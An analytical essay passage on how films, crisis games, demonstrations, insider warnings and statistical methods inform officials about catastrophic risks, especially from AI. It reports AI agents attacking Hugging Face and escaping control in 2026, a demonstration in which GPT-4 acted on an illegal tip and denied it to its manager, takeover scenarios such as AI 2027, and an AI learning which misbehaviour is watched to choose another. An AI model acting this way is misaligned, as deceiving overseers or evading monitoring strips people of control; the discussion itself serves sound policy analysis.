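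There is strong evidence that *WarGames* had some influence, because witnesses heard the president ask about it and his question led to a review. It is less clear whether the film changed the content of the policy. Specialists had warned about the same weakness since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the screenwriters. The film may have done little more than bring their warning to the president's attention.

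There is only moderate evidence that *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a terrorist who spreads an engineered virus in New York, influenced Bill Clinton's biodefence policy. The *New York Times* reported in 1998 that the book had alarmed Clinton enough for him to ask intelligence experts how credible it was, and he sought more money for biodefence that year. But by then a Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and officials had learned of large Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, so it is impossible to say how much of the money was due to the novel.

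The evidence that a film shaped Joe Biden's AI policy is weak. His aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI before signing his executive order on AI in October 2023, and that it gave him more to worry about. But Biden had already met AI experts and company heads that spring, and the White House was drafting the order by July, the month the film came out.

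In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, kills humanity. There is no sign that the scenario changed policy. When Douthat asked about pausing AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too, and the administration went on to favour faster development.

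These four cases probably make fiction look more powerful than it is. Reagan watched several hundred films as president, but people remember the one he saw before issuing a directive.

In a 2018 survey experiment, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether films affect public opinion of "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons, but people who distrust machines may simply enjoy those films more. The experiment asked some people about popular culture before asking their opinion of the weapons, and others afterwards. Heavy science fiction viewers were more opposed when they answered the popular culture questions first. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns the effect of reminding people of films they have already seen.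 Many people may oppose autonomous weapons without any influence from films. In a 2013 survey by Carpenter, 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed them.

### Exercises and demonstrations about AI

RAND has run exercises in which players act as senior American officials during an AI crisis. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, AI agents seem to be carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The players' first concern was who was responsible, because they would respond very differently to a foreign state, a terrorist group and a runaway system. This was useful to notice, because when agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not know at first whose they were.

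In another game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over a simulated decade or so. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 sessions and concluded that racing tends to destabilise the world and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on cooperation. Like Dark Winter's epidemic, these outcomes depend partly on the rules the designers wrote. Players can learn how it might feel to be in a race, but the frequency of disaster across the sessions is not an estimate of its real-world probability.

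Exercises can also reduce alarm. In a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with help from a language model. The model made little difference to the quality of their plans. Officials could reasonably have found this reassuring at the time, but the result is nearly useless as a guide to the far more capable models of late 2026. Exercises that test what AI can do may be out of date within a few months, much sooner than a record of past floods.

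There seems to be no good study of whether these games change what officials later do. Facilitators report that players find them eye-opening, but people who spend a day playing an AI crisis game were probably already interested.

A live demonstration is quicker than a film or an exercise. In September 2001 Randall Larsen, a retired colonel who had helped design Dark Winter, carried a tube of harmless powder resembling weaponised anthrax into the White House. When Cheney asked what a biological weapon looked like, Larsen said "this is what it looks like", as he recounts in NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*. Bloomberg later reported that in 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande demonstrated a risk from AI by bringing White House officials a box of test tubes whose contents could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had helped him choose them. In November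 2023, at a British government summit, Apollo Research showed GPT-4 playing a trader at an imaginary firm. The model acted on an illegal tip and then denied it to its manager.

Each demonstration proves that something is possible. Larsen's showed that guards could miss a powder, but not that terrorists could make one. Apollo's showed that a model could deceive the people it worked for without being told to, but an official who saw it once could not tell how often this happened. Students in Hertwig's gambling experiment seldom saw the rare event, whereas a presenter chooses it and shows it first. Officials can correct for this by asking how many attempts the demonstration took and what instructions the model received.

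Even a memorable demonstration may change little. PBS's *How Prepared is the U.S. For a Bioterrorism Attack?* (2011) reports the journalist Wil Hylton's conclusion that Larsen's warning had still not produced a robust plan ten years later.

### Too vivid, or too much like a film

The main objection to all these methods is that the details that make a story convincing also make it less probable. Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵), although every step seems likely. The professional analysts who were asked about an invasion of Poland misjudged the probability of a story with only two events. A reader of *AI 2027*, which tells its story almost month by month, has to keep track of many more.

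Scenario writers can fairly reply that their story is one example of how things might go, and that having to say who does what exposes gaps that would stay hidden in a vague warning. An official who rejects the exact plot of *AI 2027* as improbable has not shown that loss of control is improbable, because there may be many other routes to it.

Imagining an event does not always make it seem more likely. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle pain. When the symptoms were vague, imagining them made the disease seem less likely. If this carries over to policy, a clear story about a poisoned subway will raise concern about misuse, while a vague story about a system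 escaping human control could leave policymakers less concerned than if they had heard no story.

Because films have made loss of control familiar, a politician may also dismiss a warning about it for sounding like *The Terminator*, or keep quiet for fear of ridicule. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and the heavy viewers in Young and Carpenter's study were more worried about armed machines. But films can have both effects, since voters can tell a pollster they fear killer robots without the embarrassment a senator might risk.

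A risk's resemblance to fiction is poor evidence that it is real or that it isn't. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, but he also wrote about an invasion from Mars. Novelists and screenwriters choose dangers that make good stories, and sometimes they get them from experts. Films also need villains, which may be one reason people believe an AI system would have to be evil to be dangerous.

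### Stories for underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep the benefits of vivid scenarios while limiting their harm. (Its lead author, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, is not the Carpenter of the killer robots study.) One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, with actors, actions and a setting. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have occurred, publishes the result and starts again with a new story.

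An exercise is meant to reduce the number of disasters that nobody has thought of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that underwriters expect a certain AI catastrophe once in 1,000 years and put its cost at $2 trillion, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. If an analyst who skips the exercise has only a one-in-four chance of thinking of this catastrophe, the analyst will underestimate the yearly loss by $1.5 billion on average. In general, the average shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where π is the chance of thinking of the event without the exercise, λ is its yearly frequency and ξ is its average cost.

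However, this shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, not the true cost. The basic model assumes that the underwriters' errors about costs average out to zero, but for an event without precedent, much of the disagreement is about whether they do.

To keep fear from distorting the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters who judge how likely they are. People who write about the end of the world may come to believe in it, while an underwriter who had no part in the story can give it a very low probability. If the underwriters are frightened too, a single terrible scenario could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay the technology. This risk is greatest in the early rounds, when few other estimates can balance it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore warn against imposing the strictest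 rules just because an exercise has produced a horrifying result.

The US Treasury already asks insurers what they would lose in imaginary terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But the Treasury asks them only about losses, so this precedent gives no reason to think that they could also estimate probability, which is the harder of the two to estimate for AI.

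The level of detail is a problem here too. In the paper's AI scenario, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and then spreads it through 20 New York subway cars on a February morning. That exact attack will almost certainly never happen, so underwriters would have to estimate the chance of any sufficiently similar attack. Carpenter and colleagues don't specify which details an attack would have to share to count as similar.

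The scenario could be useful even without a probability, because it is a chain of steps and a government can look for one to break. For instance, the government could have AI companies report requests for nerve agents and then check laboratories that hold the ingredients. This works less well for loss of control, where nobody is sure what the steps are. The AI might also learn from the published scenarios what kinds of misbehaviour people were watching for, and choose another. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, although outside experts could not then check them.

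## How the source and wording of a warning affect its reception

Few officials play crisis games or read long scenarios. They usually learn of a new danger from someone's warning, and they have to decide whether to believe that person before they know much about the danger. Richard Clarke was in charge of counter-terrorism in the White House before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had warned about al-Qaeda without much success. In 2017 he and R. P. Eddy, who runs a business intelligence firm, published *Warnings*, a book about experts who foresaw disasters but could not get officials to act. They call these experts Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth who foresaw the future but was never believed.

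### What makes a warner credible

One of their Cassandras is Ivor van Heerden, who helped run a hurricane research centre at Louisiana State University. He modelled how far a storm could push the sea into New Orleans and concluded that the city's levees were much too weak. Hurricane Katrina proved him right in 2005. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke argues that people like van Heerden have enough in common for officials to tell them apart from scaremongers in advance.

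According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke thinks a credible warner is a recognised expert who works from data and has challenged other experts to find a mistake. Van Heerden easily meets this standard, since other engineers could check his model against the height of the levees. Such a challenge is weaker evidence of credibility when an event has no precedent, because critics may lack the evidence to prove the warner wrong.

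Clarke and Eddy also offer a scoring system, the "Cassandra Coefficient". The Washington Times (2017) explains that the user rates the warning, the decision-makers, the warner and the critics as high, medium, low or absent, using 24 factors. One factor is "initial occurrence syndrome", the habit of dismissing a predicted event because it has never happened. Clarke gave Big Think the example of Robert Ford, an American ambassador to Syria who foresaw the rise of the Islamic State group. He said officials in Washington thought Ford was exaggerating because they had never seen anything like it.

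Officials have some reason to be wary of predictions of unprecedented catastrophes, since most things that have never happened will not happen next year either. Their mistake is to dismiss such a prediction without asking whether the person making it has reason to think this case is different.

Garber's (2017) book review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, lists several other factors, including busy officials and a warner with an off-putting personality. These help to explain why officials ignored people who were right, but they would also lead officials to ignore an off-putting person who was wrong. A warning can therefore score highly on these factors because people are likely to neglect it, whether or not it is true.

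### The warners who were wrong

Clarke has said that his book with Eddy is about 14 people: seven whose warnings had already proved right and seven whose warnings were still unresolved. We can't learn from the first seven how often warners are right, because Clarke and Eddy chose them for having been right. Imagine that 1,000 analysts each predict the collapse of a different bank, and ten of the banks collapse. A book about those ten analysts would make them look prescient, but a regulator who believed all 1,000 would have been wrong 99% of the time.

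Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) objects that good warnings look too much like bad ones. For that reason the reviewer, a professional investor, ignores most warnings like the one about Citigroup that the book praises. The reviewer also applied the book's coefficient to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund turned out to be a huge fraud, and found that it would have given them fairly low priority. For several other warnings, the result was inconclusive.

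Other collections have the same bias. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings involve real dangers that nobody acted on.

Clarke and Eddy's other seven warnings are a fairer test, because they chose these without knowing how they would turn out. The seven include pandemics, asteroid impacts, nuclear winter and AI. A pandemic arrived within three years, although by 2017 many infectious disease experts were expecting one. For AI they chose Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warning about human extinction has not yet been confirmed or refuted.

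A list of warnings drawn up before the answers were clear gives a better measure of how often warners are right. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a list of 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s. *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the 31 warnings proved valid. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they came when the news was not already full of health scares. Heavily promoted warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others.

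These are only tendencies. Rachel Carson, for example, whose *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was writing as a journalist, and her readers had recently been through several other scares. Mazur's list also leaves out warnings that never became controversies, and scientists could eventually study the victims in his cases, which may not be possible for an unprecedented catastrophe. Still, he gives officials a reason to treat publicity as neutral. He also gives them a reason to care about the 13 mistakes, since false alarms damage regulators' credibility and make it harder for them to deal with the next danger.

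### How a claim becomes a security threat

An official can believe a warning and still treat the danger as one problem among many. Political scientists use the term securitisation for the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998. A speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or something else worth protecting. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can take steps that would normally be unacceptable, such as assuming emergency powers. *A Well-Intentioned Curse*, published by E-International Relations, quotes Buzan and colleagues as saying that this "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

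Many attempts stop partway. Several parliaments have declared a climate emergency, for example, without adopting anything that resembles emergency measures.

Securitisation theory is about what people accept, which may differ from what is true. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, describes security as "not an objective condition" but a status that people construct. Yet an asteroid heading for Earth would be just as deadly if nobody treated it as a security threat. The theory can help explain how officials react to a warning, but they can't use it to decide whether to believe the warning.

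Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why claims about threats to all of humanity so often fail to win acceptance. His doctoral dissertation, summarized in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, argued that the outcome depends on the great powers, because no institution can act for humanity as a whole. Their leaders hear one story in which the technology threatens everyone and rivals must cooperate to control it, and a competing story in which the rival is the threat and each country needs to stay ahead. If leaders accept the second story, they fear the other country more than they fear extinction.

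Sears examined atomic energy in the 1940s, the treaty banning biological weapons, and AI since 2014. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb and refused. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making the weapons. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had the most influence, and what leaders personally believed about the threat.

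His explanation is plausible, but all three cases are failures he was trying to explain. He would also have needed some clear successes in which the same conditions were absent. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations too ad hoc and look instead at how people think about time, since a claim about extinction implies that humanity's time may run out.

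Success might also not be a good thing. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether security policy on behalf of humanity would protect people or spread the power of those in charge of it. This is a reasonable worry about AI, because some of the people who claim to speak for humanity run the companies building the technology.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, when he resigned and posted his warning on 8 September. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) implies that he had spent all three years at Anthropic.

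Coxon made two claims that are easy to confuse. One was that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The other was that this belief was justified, because the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and would soon have systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, and two of them backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks said that extinction could come within a few years, as Solender reported. Their support is strong evidence that the belief was sincere, but much weaker evidence that it was justified.

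Members of Congress responded within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on the testing of advanced AI, China's access to chips and the threat of cyberattacks. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

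House leaders did much less. The House had four working days left before a six-week break for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that he warned that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate, and that this would endanger all Americans. This is the contest Sears described between claims about national security and claims about humanity's security. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for urgent action but had not decided whether to back a select committee. Many of his colleagues talked about dealing with AI in 2027, if they won a majority.

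Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as little more than a fear of data centres and change, expressed in well-crafted tweets. He said that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with government could deal with the risks. But Michael was hardly a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael's department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

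The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong objected instead that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Distrusting such predictions is a sensible rule of thumb because most of them fail. But any warning of human extinction is extreme, so an official who always follows the rule will reject a true warning along with the false ones. This Democrat, the most senior member of their party on a House or Senate committee, admitted that Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported a select committee because it could "do that work for me".

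By the standards of securitisation theory, Coxon and his colleagues had only partly succeeded by mid-September. They had reached an enormous audience and convinced some of it, but Congress had not adopted any exceptional measures.

### What the timing can show

OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had reported a similar escape around the same time. The government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August. But the rush of calls for urgent action in Congress came only after Coxon's post, seven weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack.

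The timing does not establish that a few employees' words mattered more than the incident. Congress was in recess until 14 September, and investigators were still publishing details of the attack in August. An election was approaching, so Democrats had a reason to criticize the government for inaction. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Some of the reaction in Congress was to these powerful men rather than to Coxon.

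Several prominent employees had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety in recent years without causing such alarm in Congress. The July incident had not caused it by itself either, so it may have taken both the incident and a resignation. But this is only one case, and Coxon's post was also blunter than earlier warnings, and his colleagues endorsed it more quickly.

### Should officials believe insiders?

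AI companies have sometimes warned that their own technology could endanger humanity. Fortune reports that sceptics see these warnings as part of an effort to make the products seem all-powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and an investor who hears that a system might overpower humanity could easily conclude that it can also do skilled work such as accounting. Large companies may also welcome regulation if smaller competitors would find it harder to comply.

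Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he gave up his job and his equity in Anthropic to make it. People are right to give more weight to a statement when the speaker gives something up to make it, because a liar would have to make the same sacrifice. It is hard to say how large Coxon's sacrifice was, since he had only four months to earn equity and he became famous overnight.

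His statement is better evidence of sincerity, because a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to want an employee to accuse it of "gambling with our lives" or to give senators a reason to ban its next product. The sceptics' explanation is more convincing when executives boast vaguely about how powerful their systems will be. Amodei's essay is harder to judge, because a slowdown would cost Anthropic money but might also help the current leaders stay ahead if all companies slowed down together.

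Sincere people can still be wrong, and they can all be wrong for the same reason. Someone who expects AI to be extremely powerful is more likely to apply to Anthropic in the first place, and will then spend every day with others who expect the same. Their agreement is therefore worth less than it seems. To take invented numbers, say an official thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and that an insider is twice as likely to give a warning if it is. Three insiders who reached their views independently should raise the official's estimate to about 30%:

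(1/19) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/19, or 8 chances in 27

If all three picked up the same view from the same colleagues, they count as one, and the estimate should rise only to about 10%.

Insiders are most useful for information that outsiders lack. Some OpenAI employees knew about the Medicare break-in weeks before the public did. An official who meets a worried employee could learn more by asking about unpublished tests and incidents than by asking for a probability of doom. Investigators can then check the answers, regardless of who gave them or why.

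### Which words persuade people

Experts on catastrophic risk have often advised one another to tone down warnings. In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) interviewed 44 specialists from 11 countries for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and also spoke to people who had helped bring nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change to public attention. They recommended talking about "pandemics" instead of "global catastrophic biological risks", offering solutions alongside the danger, and choosing moderate scenarios over the most extreme ones, so that people would not lose hope.

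This advice draws on long experience, but it reflects what experts believe persuades people. Schoch-Spana and colleagues did not test different wordings on officials. Their historical cases also suggest that wording has a limited effect. For example, warnings about bioterrorism had little effect on policymakers until the anthrax letters of 2001.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

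Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and pay most attention to things they can relate to their own lives. The survey cannot show which of these explanations is right. Respondents also had to rank the messages, so one that came last might still have persuaded many of them. Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

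Staff at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the study partly to find out how to mobilise the public to demand limits on AI. They argue that concern about jobs and children can create support for rules that also reduce the larger risks. This may work for some rules, but a law to protect children from chatbots would do little to stop an AI system from escaping a company's control.

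The research firm Engagious tested longer arguments on focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). It ran two rounds, each with liberal and conservative men and women. In the first, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which it says had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack before, and many were horrified.

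This would suggest that a real event can persuade people who distrust the companies' leaders, but the evidence is weak. The summary omits the number of participants and the source of funding. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped as much as the incident did.

The July groups also supported all six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These policies included tests by the Department of Energy and a compulsory kill switch. Politicians may not need to convince voters that extinction is possible to win support for testing AI, though they probably would for something as costly as a pause.

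ControlAI, a British campaign group, has taken almost the opposite approach from the one Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. Its campaigners, including Leticia García Martínez, tell lawmakers directly that AI could cause human extinction. The statement they ask parliamentarians to support starts by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have said the same. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed it by December 2025. ControlAI ran the briefings itself and had no comparison group that heard a milder version, so no one can say whether bluntness helped. Still, its experience shows that lawmakers will sometimes sign a warning that performs badly in a survey of the public. Unlike survey respondents, who see one sentence, politicians in a private meeting have time to ask questions.

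Some critics worry that warnings about AI causing human extinction distract people from harms it is already doing, such as spreading false information or discriminating against job applicants. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with a total of about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more throughout.

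That is good evidence that concern about one issue does not reduce people's concern about the other, at least after they read a few headlines. But legislatures have limited time. With four working days left before the election, the House could not have debated extinction, chatbots and data centres at any length without dropping something else.

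## How probabilities are estimated without a record of past cases

Analysts estimate how likely floods and fires are by counting past cases. When there are none to count, people often say that the disaster has never happened, usually meaning that the risk must be small. A longer record without the disaster supports a lower estimate of the risk.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians often refuse to believe in luck that had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so they find the value of *p* at which

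(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and rule out anything higher. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Drug researchers use the rule of three to estimate how high the risk of a side effect could be when no one in a trial has had it. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a stroke, the risk of a stroke could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns researchers not to conclude that a drug is safe just because they saw no harm.

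Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. When an event has not happened in n years, the rule of three puts its annual probability at no more than 3/n, with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is at most 3/200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000. This limit covers all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the same reasoning with other cut-offs. One of them rules out an annual risk above one in 14,000, because humans would then have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long.

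Two years without disaster are far weaker evidence. The shortcut 3/*n* gives an impossible 150%, so one has to solve the original equation, (1 − *p*)² = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 78%. Two disaster-free years of a new technology therefore rule out only annual risks above about 78%. Even someone who rejected every risk that made two such years less than 50% likely could rule out only annual risks above about 29%.

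These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. People easily confuse the two. Around 1999, some members of the public worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated from astronomical observations that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million, and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that this doesn't follow, because a risk at the upper limit would add up to a 63% chance of destroying the planet over 50 million ten-year runs.

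The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is reasonable for asteroids but not for AI. Counting safe years of AI is like running a drug trial in which the dose keeps going up. If the risk doubles every year, the latest year accounts for about half of all the risk so far, however long the record is. We could then learn no more about the current risk from ten clean years than from two clean years of a steady risk, and could again rule out only a risk above about 78%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore limit their result to hazards that have stayed constant or declined, and say that it offers no such guarantee about nuclear weapons or AI.

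### Nobody observes their own extinction

Anyone who checks whether their species has survived will find that it has, however high the risk was. If a disaster killed everyone on all but one of a thousand planets with intelligent life, the survivors would see an unbroken record of survival and might conclude that the universe is safe. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to illustrate how this leads survivors to underestimate the danger.

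In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom use the Earth's formation date to estimate the risk of cosmic disasters without a record of past ones. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before anything destroyed them. The Earth formed fairly late, so the disasters are probably rare.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this problem affects estimates of the risk of human extinction. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step could happen by chance at any time, their upper limits on the risk less than double, however unlikely the step is. This is because, if the extinction rate were very high, the few species that reached the step would mostly have reached it early,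 and so would look back on a record much shorter than 200,000 years.

The record becomes useless only if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also checked their limits against the fossil record of other species, because people could study fossils whether or not *Homo erectus* had survived. That species lasted more than 1.7 million years.

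Even in the most pessimistic model, the years since people became able to keep records count in full as evidence. Observer selection is therefore probably a minor problem for estimating the risk from AI. The bigger problems are that the record is short and the technology keeps changing.

### Calculating whether the air would burn

Physics can sometimes be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without any record of past cases. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview in which Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the bomb, recalled the discussion. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made enough of them fuse, the heat might make nearby nuclei fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the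 world. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile did a calculation and found the idea "incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague later calculated in more detail whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the most extreme temperatures. Heating enough air to such a temperature would also have taken a far larger bomb than any then planned.

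This was a strong argument, but it didn't produce a probability. The physicists acknowledged a remote possibility of air burning in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. The story still acquired a famous number. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Three in a million was therefore Compton's limit, not the calculated figure. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and presumably a slip.

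Nobody seems to have calculated the three-in-a-million risk. Kent looked for a calculation that could have produced the figure and found none. Bethe gave two different explanations. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck's article.

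Bethe insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not merely improbable. He was right, but physicists can make mistakes, and when a calculated risk is tiny, the chance of an error in the calculation may be much larger. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about six million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one type of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

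### Near misses and chains of events

Without a theory as good as nuclear physics, analysts can study occasions when a disaster almost happened. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine the lower figure with an assumption that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction. The risk of extinction in 1962 would then have been about one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the risk from all natural causes.

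Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. But someone still has to judge how near they were. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis, for example, was a guess. Nobody knows whether the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were one step from escaping human control, which would make the incident a near miss, or ten steps away, which would make it much less alarming.

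Another approach is to divide a disaster into the steps it requires. For the disaster feared at Brookhaven, "strange matter" would have to be stable, some of it would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to make it. It would then have to survive long enough to slow down, and finally consume ordinary matter in a runaway reaction. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt the first three steps, and the disaster could not happen if any one of them failed. They also noted that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. However, the limits this placed on the probability of disaster ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 billion, depending on what they assumed.

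The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the method to AI in 2021. He identified six steps by which AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Splitting the problem into steps lets critics identify which step they think is wrong, but small changes to the steps' probabilities can change the total a lot. Lowering each of the original probabilities by ten percentage points reduces the total to 1.6%, while raising each by ten (and treating the last step as certain) increases it to 13%. The method also covers only the route that the analyst thought of.

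### Asking 272 experts

Carlsmith's six probabilities were one person's judgement. In expert elicitation, researchers systematically collect the judgements of many experts. In one version, the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most famous.

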